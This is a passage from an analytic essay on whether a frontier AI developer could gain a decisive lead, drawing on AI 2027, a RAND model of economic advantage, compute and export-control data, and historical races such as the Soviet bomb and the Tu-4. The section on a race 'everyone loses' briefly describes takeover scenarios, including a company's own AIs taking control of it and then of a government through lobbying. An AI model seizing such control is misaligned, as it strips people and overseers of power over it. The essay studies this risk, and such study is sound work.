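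Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that faster progress would shorten the lead needed for a decisive advantage. He thought a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era, when the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If everyone sped up 10 to 100 times, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader would only have to keep its lead for a few years while the world accelerated, without widening it.

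In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration, keeping their own discoveries secret while still using public research. They rely on huge investments or government money. The front-runner starts a year ahead of the next project, and spying, leaks and sales narrow that lead to six months. He thought progress by then would be so fast that six months could well be enough for a decisive advantage.

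The sketch works only if leaks don't speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up less, because people would still work in the same sorts of companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to make its first bomb. But a thief who copies a model's weights has much less left to do than someone who steals the design of a bomb. Kokotajlo later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that, according to security experts at major AI labs, the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated the labs already.

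*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his own review, weakened his argument more by acknowledging that general acceleration shortens leads measured in time. This undermines his claim that the leader would probably keep its lead, but not his claim that a lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster. In a reply to a reader of the review, he said a decisive advantage was still "probably" more likely with AI than in earlier accelerations.

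This argument assumes that the leader hoards its technology. If it published or sold every discovery, its rivals would speed up along with it, and its lead would be only the time they needed to put the discoveries to use. But a leader that hoards gives up the income from selling its discoveries. Yudkowsky compares this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys books with the proceeds, instead of keeping the novel to himself. A project that sells its innovations may likewise outgrow one that keeps them to itself. If total spending on AI doubled every year, a hoarder with a fixed budget that began at 20 percent of the total would have 2.5 percent after three years.

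Kokotajlo answered that a few years might be enough. By 2019 DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, but its parent company kept funding it. Funding such losses gets harder in a boom, when a budget that is large one year is small by the next. A government could solve the problem by taxing the booming companies to pay for a secret project. A company could sell its system's work without revealing how the system was made, much as search engines do, though its customers would still learn something from the answers.

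Whether hoarding makes sense therefore depends on how long the leader expects takeoff to last. A company has little use for next year's revenue if it thinks superintelligence is weeks away, but can't do without that revenue if it expects takeoff to last ten years.

### A race that someone wins or everyone loses

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of a race in which AI research accelerates. The competitors of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, are three to nine months behind it. If OpenBrain's research ran at ten times the old rate, that lag would equal two and a half to seven and a half years of progress at the old rate.

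The scenario illustrates how self-improvement could end the race, but it is not evidence that this will happen. It drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It aims for accuracy but calls the task impossible and describes itself as one of many possible futures. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for generally capable AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

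AI 2027 has two endings. The "race" ending came first, and the "slowdown" ending was added to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. A company with the same head start can therefore end up in very different places, depending partly on whether it slows down.

People who say that self-improvement makes the race irrelevant can mean two things. One is that the leader has won, because its system does what the leader wants and the rivals' systems arrive too late to challenge it. The other is that everyone has lost, including the leader, because the system isn't under its maker's control, in which case it would make little difference which company built it.

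Yudkowsky worried mostly about losing control. He expected an AI with carelessly chosen goals to turn the galaxies into something worthless to humans. He also thought a safe AI would have to delay some improvements until its makers had verified its goals well enough, which could make it slower than a reckless competitor's AI. On this view, a short lead is dangerous even for the leader because it leaves little time for checking.

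Kokotajlo told Rodriguez about a similar danger. He said that if no more than five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything, and at present nobody can choose what those minds value. In his review he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, usually after its own AIs had taken control of the company. He doesn't expect a takeover to look like a company fighting the government.

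He and several co-authors have since written *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the plan would have the United States and China be extremely open with each other about their AI research, to prevent a race that could end in catastrophe. Such openness would make little sense to a government that feared only the other side winning. A government that feared a system nobody controls might accept it, because racing to catch up could create a second one.

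## The case that compute and money preserve a lead

A leader may be able to stay ahead without an intelligence explosion. Suppose its AI is somewhat better than its rival's, so more businesses use it. Its engineers study that use to improve the system, and the income pays for data centres that the rival can't afford. Each advantage helps produce the next, even if the AI does no research.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report that models competition between two economies, gives the fullest version of this argument. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback of this kind puts it out of the follower's reach. This doesn't mean that the leader can force the follower to do anything, and the advantage may not be permanent, since conditions can change.

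### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

Each economy in the model produces goods with capital, human workers and AI. The quality of its technology determines how much each unit of labour, human or AI, produces. Its deployment intensity is how much AI labour it uses. An economy that runs one AI agent for every worker, each as productive as a person, has in effect doubled its workforce. An economy's hardware capacity is how much AI its chips, data centres and power supply can run.

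Sytsma measures the gaps between leader and follower in natural logarithms, so that advantages which multiply each other can be added up. A gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, 2.3 means ten times and 4.6 means a hundred times. Three equations describe how the gaps change each year:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta\,\Delta\bar z$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau(\Delta z - \Delta h)^+$$

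$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta x$, $\Delta z$, $\Delta h$ | gaps in technology, deployment and hardware (a dot means change per year) | calculated |
| $\Delta\bar z$ | the deployment gap that hardware allows: the smaller of $\Delta z$ and $\Delta h$ | calculated |
| $\Delta y$ | gap in income per person | calculated |
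| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | the leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| $\lambda_x$ | how fast the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or grows (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | how much a deployment lead improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
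| $\rho$ | how much a technology lead increases the leader's deployment | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | how strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | how much an income lead adds to the leader's hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The small plus sign in the second equation means that the last term counts only when it is positive, which happens when the leader's deployment lead is larger than its hardware lead.

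A negative $\lambda_x$ represents diffusion. At −0.14 a year, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive $\lambda_x$, which makes a technology lead grow faster as it gets larger. The third position concerns the case where $\lambda_x$ is negative.

### How quickly a lead turns into income

A technology lead is worth more if the leader also has the factories, buildings and equipment to exploit it. Sytsma gives ordinary capital a weight of $\alpha = 0.3$ in the income gap, so

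$$\Delta y = 0.3\,\Delta\kappa + 0.7\,(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

where $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per person. If investors respond at once to higher productivity, capital keeps pace with it, and an economy that becomes twice as productive as its rival also becomes twice as rich. If capital has to build up out of savings, that economy is only about 1.6 times as rich at first. With 10 percent of capital wearing out each year, it takes roughly ten years to close half of the remaining shortfall in capital.

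Hardware may also be plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | technology and deployment can feed each other, and income follows at once | hardware caps deployment, unless income buys more of it quickly enough |
| **Slow capital** | the same feedback, but income takes years to follow | income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce each other with delays |

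An economy can move from one case to another, for example when it runs out of chips. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the leader's gains but doesn't affect whether its technology lead grows or shrinks. A follower would have more time, but it couldn't count on caution among the leader's investors to close the gap.

### When better technology and wider use feed each other

Suppose the head starts have ended, hardware is plentiful, and diffusion is shrinking the gaps in both technology and deployment. The leader's technology lead can still grow, but only if the leader learns more from its extra deployment than diffusion takes away, which requires $\beta\Delta z > |\lambda_x|\Delta x$. Its deployment lead grows only if its better technology attracts enough new use to outweigh diffusion, which requires $\rho\Delta x > |\lambda_z|\Delta z$.

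The first condition means the deployment gap must be more than $|\lambda_x|/\beta$ times the technology gap. The second means it must be less than $\rho/|\lambda_z|$ times the technology gap. Some ratio between the two gaps satisfies both conditions only if the first number is smaller than the second, or

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The table uses decay rates of −0.14 for technology and −0.20 for deployment, whose product is 0.028. It shows what happens to a leader 1.5 times as rich as the follower if capital adjusts quickly, once the two gaps have settled into a steady ratio.

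| $\beta$ and $\rho$, each | Their product | Change in the gap per year | Leader's income after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | −6% | 1.1 times the follower's |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | +3% | 2.2 times |
| 0.29 | 0.084 | +13% | about 100 times |

In the middle row, the lead widens without an intelligence explosion, but the follower has nearly half the leader's income after 20 years and can still compete. Modest increases in both numbers make the lead overwhelming. Nobody has measured either number for generally capable AI. A $\beta$ of 0.20 would mean that an economy with twice its rival's effective workforce increases its technology lead by about 15 percent a year from experience alone, which seems high.

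### Scarce hardware can protect the leader

A chip shortage might help the follower by keeping the leader from deploying its better AI everywhere, and Sytsma finds that it does slow the leader down. But if the leader is richer, it can buy more of the scarce chips, run more AI, learn from it and become richer still.

When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is $\Delta x + \Delta h$, and the same reasoning as before gives the condition for a growing lead:

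$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

With $\lambda_x$ at −0.14, $\lambda_h$ at −0.20 and $\beta$ at 0.20, the lead grows only if $\mu$ is above 0.082. Sytsma chose the range of $\mu$ to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year, so the threshold corresponds to about 8 percent of GDP. The top of the range is meant to resemble a wartime mobilisation, and the bottom reflects worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, about $410 billion a year or 0.4 percent of world GDP. If the leader learned much more from deployment, with $\beta$ at 0.90, less than 3 percent of GDP would be enough for the lead to grow.

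Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in 2025, but its compute spending was growing more slowly, at about threefold a year, so the smaller spender was gaining on the larger one. A company with a promising product can raise money for chips from investors long before its profits could pay for them, which makes a lead based on reinvesting profits harder to defend.

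### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower, which would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

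| Length of head start | Hundredfold lead, fast capital | Hundredfold lead, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half of all the runs produced a hundredfold lead, and about a fifth converged. The rest were diverging slowly, and their leaders were on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

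These results appear to strongly support a lasting lead only if there is an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold lead, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. Reinvestment in hardware produced the lead in another 80, and the flywheel alone produced it in two. The flywheel seldom lasted long enough by itself because growing deployment soon ran short of hardware.

The choice of ranges explains much of this. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had self-improvement built in. Nearly four in five of those reached a hundredfold lead. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82 (about 5 percent) did, and more than half converged. So money and compute alone could produce an overwhelming lead in the model, but they rarely did in these simulations.

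The top of the range for $\lambda_x$ is a rough guess. Sytsma started with an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. If rivals copied faster than that, the highest values would be too high. The flywheel's ranges are just as uncertain. With the decay rates of −0.14 and −0.20 used above, about 87 percent of evenly drawn pairs of $\beta$ and $\rho$ satisfy the flywheel condition, because most numbers between 0 and 1 are large enough.

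### What a follower could still do

Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold lead and let the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains for building more capacity. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Sytsma modelled weak, medium and strong versions of each policy.

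| Follower's policy | Hundredfold leads avoided, with self-improvement | Avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works badly against self-improvement because the technology lead would still reinforce itself. Medium denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.04, which would take it from 0.25 to 0.21. In runs where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold lead, it delayed that lead by an average of 1.3 years with self-improvement and 6.9 years without.

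Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold leads if the follower started early enough, but far fewer if it waited. In the runs without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal: strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold mark it worked three times as often as weak denial. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

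A follower with a fifth of the leader's income also can't restrict the leader's access to chips unless it controls a part of the supply chain that the leader can't easily replace.

### Where the model is too simple

The equations are linear, so the feedback is equally strong whether the two economies are nearly equal or one is 50 times as rich as the other. Sytsma suggests that large gaps might speed up diffusion, since a follower far behind has more to gain from imitation. If so, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead settle at a large but finite size. The parameters also stay the same for the whole 20 years, and innovations arrive smoothly, with no breakthroughs.

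Perfect substitution is another strong assumption. AI in this model can do every job a person can, so each additional AI worker is as useful as the last. If some work still needed people, each additional AI worker would add less than the last, and a deployment lead would bring in less income. According to an appendix to the report, a decisive advantage would still be possible in this case, but its size and timing would depend on how much AI each economy already uses.

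The model leaves out trade in goods and AI services, which might let a follower gain from the leader's progress. It also assumes that the AI's owners keep control of it.

I would add the speed of diffusion to these problems.

 

Even at the fastest diffusion rate in Sytsma's range, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. In the earlier example based on Gan's model of a pause, diffusion closed 13 percent of the gap every month, which would halve it in about five months. At that speed, and with deployment still decaying at −0.20, $\beta$ and $\rho$ would each have to exceed 0.57, instead of 0.17, for the flywheel to work. Neither diffusion rate was measured, and Sytsma's technology gap covers the whole economy, where new methods probably spread more slowly than among AI developers.

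### Whether efficiency can make up for less compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In the earlier example, where each step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, that would leave them a full step behind unless they used their compute more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, considers whether developers in that position can catch up this way.

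A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If the richer developer starts with ten times as much compute and both become three times as efficient, the richer one still has ten times as much effective compute.

Compute and money help a developer invent better methods. A developer with little compute has good reason to look for them, and it risks less money on an unusual design than a company whose training runs are many times larger. But AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works at scale, so the richer company can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save more compute at larger scales. Richer companies can pay more for talent, too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the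 cost of living.

The poorer developer could also copy the leader's methods or train on its models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods gives the poorer developer anything close to a tenfold advantage, because ideas and researchers move in both directions.

Distillation looks more promising, because a follower that trains on the leader's outputs might come close to the frontier with several times less compute than it would otherwise need. If it needed only a quarter as much, a tenfold deficit would shrink to 2.5-fold, or about 0.4 of a step.

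Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't offset a tenfold deficit in compute, but it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, though OpenAI had released o1 first.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. As a rough estimate, a follower with equal labour and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed, and would need 6.6 times as much labour to keep up. For now it might hire some of that extra labour. But if AI systems did all the research, labour would also depend on compute, and a follower with a tenth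 of the leader's labour and compute would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed.

Chinese developers have nevertheless done well with less. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits them with algorithms that cut the cost of attention by an order of magnitude. Attention, which relates each piece of text to the others, accounts for only part of a language model's cost, and American developers can adopt the same algorithms if they learn how they work. Another of Osmonbekov's sources, the co-founder of a company that measures how businesses use AI, estimates that some Chinese models handle around 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

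In Sytsma's terms, a cheap model like that could keep the deployment gap small even while the technology gap stays large. The follower would then get some of the income and experience that the leader needs for its flywheel.

### Better algorithms may be easier to copy than data centres

Anthropic published evidence in December 2026 that seems to conflict with Epoch AI's. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

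These statements are compatible, because developers use compute both to discover better methods and to train models with them. If better methods keep the final training run fairly small, the leader's extra compute helps mainly with discovering those methods. A follower that obtains them doesn't have to repeat all the experiments behind them.

It might then need surprisingly few chips. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated maximum for Nvidia's H200, then 100,000 of them would perform $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* that slowing the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters may soon stop working, if it hasn't already. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may well have used more computation.

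Kaplan's figures are therefore good news for a follower only if it can learn the leader's methods. Otherwise, it has to make its own discoveries with less compute for experiments. Anthropic also believes that it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to comments by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is right, a rival with equal compute but inferior methods would still be behind.

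### How chip export controls affect the lead

A government can try to limit a foreign follower's compute by restricting chip sales. The United States has done this to China, though not consistently. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher) reports that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to meet the export limits. In August 2026 a limited number of the more powerful H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent. American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

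Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy, until the United States closed that loophole in November 2026 (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole*). Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

Export controls have failed to keep many restricted chips out of China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there.

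We can use the hardware equation to illustrate what the American controls could achieve. If they halved the speed at which China closes the hardware gap, changing $\lambda_h$ from −0.20 to −0.10, the United States in the earlier reinvestment example would need to spend only about 4 percent of GDP a year on extra AI infrastructure, instead of 8 percent, for its lead to grow. Sytsma's simulated denial policies don't show how well these controls work, because the United States is ahead and in those simulations the follower restricts the leader.

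That benefit could fade. Kok and colleagues also report that China is pushing harder for self-reliance, and good enough domestic chips would close the hardware gap faster later on. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

Export controls also don't help one American company stay ahead of another, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all buy the best chips. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve than to prevent any single training run. A Chinese company that already knew how to train a frontier model with $10^{26}$ operations could set aside enough chips for a month and serve fewer customers in the meantime.

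## What earlier technology races show

People who expect rivals to catch up often point to the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, while much of its economy was still recovering from the war. The Soviet programme had very little of the industry it needed, but it knew that a bomb could be built, and it had an official American account of the project and thousands of pages of stolen documents.

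### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet work on a bomb began before Hiroshima. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small laboratory since 1943, and spies had told Moscow a good deal about the British and American projects. Kurchatov learned little from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was feasible, but the explosion led Stalin to make the project a national priority. Two weeks later, he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a committee with first call on labour and materials. According to *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, American success ensured that everyone else would want the bomb.

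That same August, the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, it contained much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium from reactors starts reacting too early for that, so the Americans had to squeeze it from all sides with precisely shaped explosives, a method called implosion. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, an American high-school physics teacher reportedly used the Smyth Report in 1946 to calculate the size of an atomic bomb. The report was much less useful for purifying and machining plutonium.

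Spies supplied much of the rest. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on plans for the implosion bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a September 1944 letter in which Kurchatov mentions about 3,000 pages of new espionage material. After the war, another Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them American and classified, in the security service's safes.

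To get plutonium, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, produce very pure graphite, build reactors and learn to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. The dates show that the lag changed little along the way.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor to sustain a chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 months |
| First large reactor for making plutonium | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 months |
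| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |

The Americans took about 31 months to get from their first chain reaction to a bomb, and the Soviets took about 32, even though they had the American plans. The Soviet Union was poorer and would probably have needed longer without the plans, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. But the plans mostly helped with design, while the slowest part of the work was producing the plutonium. Dennis adds that Soviet engineers had to reinvent practices that the Americans had learned on the job and that no document fully described.

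Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union, even though it had better access to people who had worked on the American bomb. It had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos, and Fuchs worked for the British programme after the war. But an American law of 1946 cut off Britain's access to American nuclear research, and the British government didn't decide to build a bomb until January 1947, whereas the Soviet Union made the bomb its first priority.

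### Copying the B-29

The Soviet Union also needed an aircraft that could carry the bomb. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft as exactly as possible. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949.

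Soviet engineers copied the B-29 part by part, and it was still hard. The bomber's aluminium skin was measured in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled metal in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet for each part and check its strength again. They also couldn't tell from a finished part how to make its alloy. They used Soviet designs for the engines and guns.

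The Soviet Tu-4, a copy of Boeing's B-29 bomber, first flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it. The B-29 had first flown 25 months after the American army ordered prototypes in August 1940. The Soviet Union probably couldn't have designed such an advanced bomber itself that quickly, but having three complete B-29s to copy didn't make it much faster than Boeing. Boeing's B-47 jet bomber flew in December 1947, more than a year before the Tu-4 entered service. The Tu-4 only matched the American bomber of 1944, but it could carry an atomic bomb.

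### How long the second country usually took

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the dates on which countries acquired several strategic technologies. The second country typically followed the first within a few months to a few years. His examples include these:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
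| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Some of these lags depend heavily on definitions. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only a fairly small part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. The American spaceflight of May 1961 lasted 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union's Yuri Gagarin.

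Bostrom infers that the leading AI project would probably also be a few months to a few years ahead. He expects better communication and surveillance to shorten lags, but not to eliminate them. One project may have better staff or come across a better idea, and a rival pursuing a different approach could need many months to switch, even if it is watching the leader closely.

These lags measure the time between the two countries' successes, but in most cases both countries were already working on the technology when the first one succeeded. The United States was preparing a satellite before Sputnik, so its four-month lag doesn't mean that a country starting after Sputnik could have launched a satellite in four months.

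The list also leaves out races in which nobody finished second. The Soviet Union was building its own moon rocket when hundreds of millions of people watched the American moon landing in 1969. It gave up a few years later, after four failed launches. Knowing that a landing was possible didn't help much when the rocket kept failing and most of the prestige had already gone to the United States.

### What it costs companies to imitate each other

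Commercial products provide many more cases. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic study of imitation costs in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they chose 48 new products, more or less at random, from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, they relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firms.

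"Imitation Costs and Patents" (1981) reports that legally imitating a product cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. The cost includes everything from applied research to factories and marketing. The time runs from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. About one product in seven was no cheaper to copy than to invent. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents didn't disclose. Patents were a weak barrier, typically raising the cost of imitation by about 11 percent. Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that competitors imitated about 60 percent of the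 patented innovations within four years.

Imitators may save far more on research than the 65 percent figure suggests, because that figure also includes the cost of factories, which they still have to pay for. Suppose an innovator spends half its budget on research and half on factories and marketing. If an imitator spends the same amount on factories and marketing but only 65 percent as much overall, its research costs 30 percent as much as the innovator's.

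In 1985 Mansfield published a second study, on how quickly information leaks. Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

Together, the two studies suggest that learning how something works is often the quicker part of copying it. If a product took five years to develop, a rival that needed 70 percent as long would take three and a half. The rival would typically know how the product worked after the first year, and would spend much of the remaining two and a half years turning that knowledge into its own product.

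Some of the information travels through conversation. Von Hippel (1988) points out in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often can't find the specialised know-how they need in any publication, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors. Firms also differ in how well they use what they learn. Mansfield reports in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* that Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm.

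These studies mostly covered ordinary products and relied on figures supplied by the firms themselves. After the first generally capable AI system appears, rivals trying to catch up and a leader trying to keep its secrets would both have much more at stake than companies making competing chemicals.

### Know-how that documents leave out

The know-how that made some of the products Mansfield studied so expensive to copy is largely tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words or drawings. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and interviews with designers to study its role in making bombs. They concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new designers learned from the old ones, the weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented.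 Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing.

The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the task. By early 1943 they understood the basic physics, and some thought that building a bomb would be easy once they had the fissile material. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had to work out how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, set off many detonators at almost the same instant and shape plutonium, a metal that had barely existed before the war.

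Decades later, powerful computers still hadn't replaced experience. The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed considered a program's prediction pretty good if the explosion's yield came within 25 percent of it. Dennis reports that an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years at the American laboratories to become a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgment.

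The Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests still failed, and one left the test tower standing. The tests failed partly because Livermore had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials instead of copying what worked.

Other evidence suggests that the barrier is lower than this. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts a 1960s experiment in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in less than three years, though they never had to build it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded with their first tests. Dennis concludes that a country without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to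 be stopped altogether.

Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with exceptional manual skill. Manufacturers later built that skill into machines that any trained technician can use.

### Why stolen fighter designs weren't enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. It compares Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

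*Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany was poorly placed to respond because it had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships and its naval chief had obstructed research on turbines. Even so, it matched the new British ships within three to five years. German steelmakers already produced excellent armour, and civilian industry could supply much of the rest. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British ships hit with 2.45 percent of their shots and German ships with 2.3 percent.

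China had far more help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It bought Russian engines and hired engineers who had worked for Western firms. It began work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, twelve years after the F-22 entered service. Gilli and Gilli judge that the J-20 was still inferior in stealth, engines and probably software.

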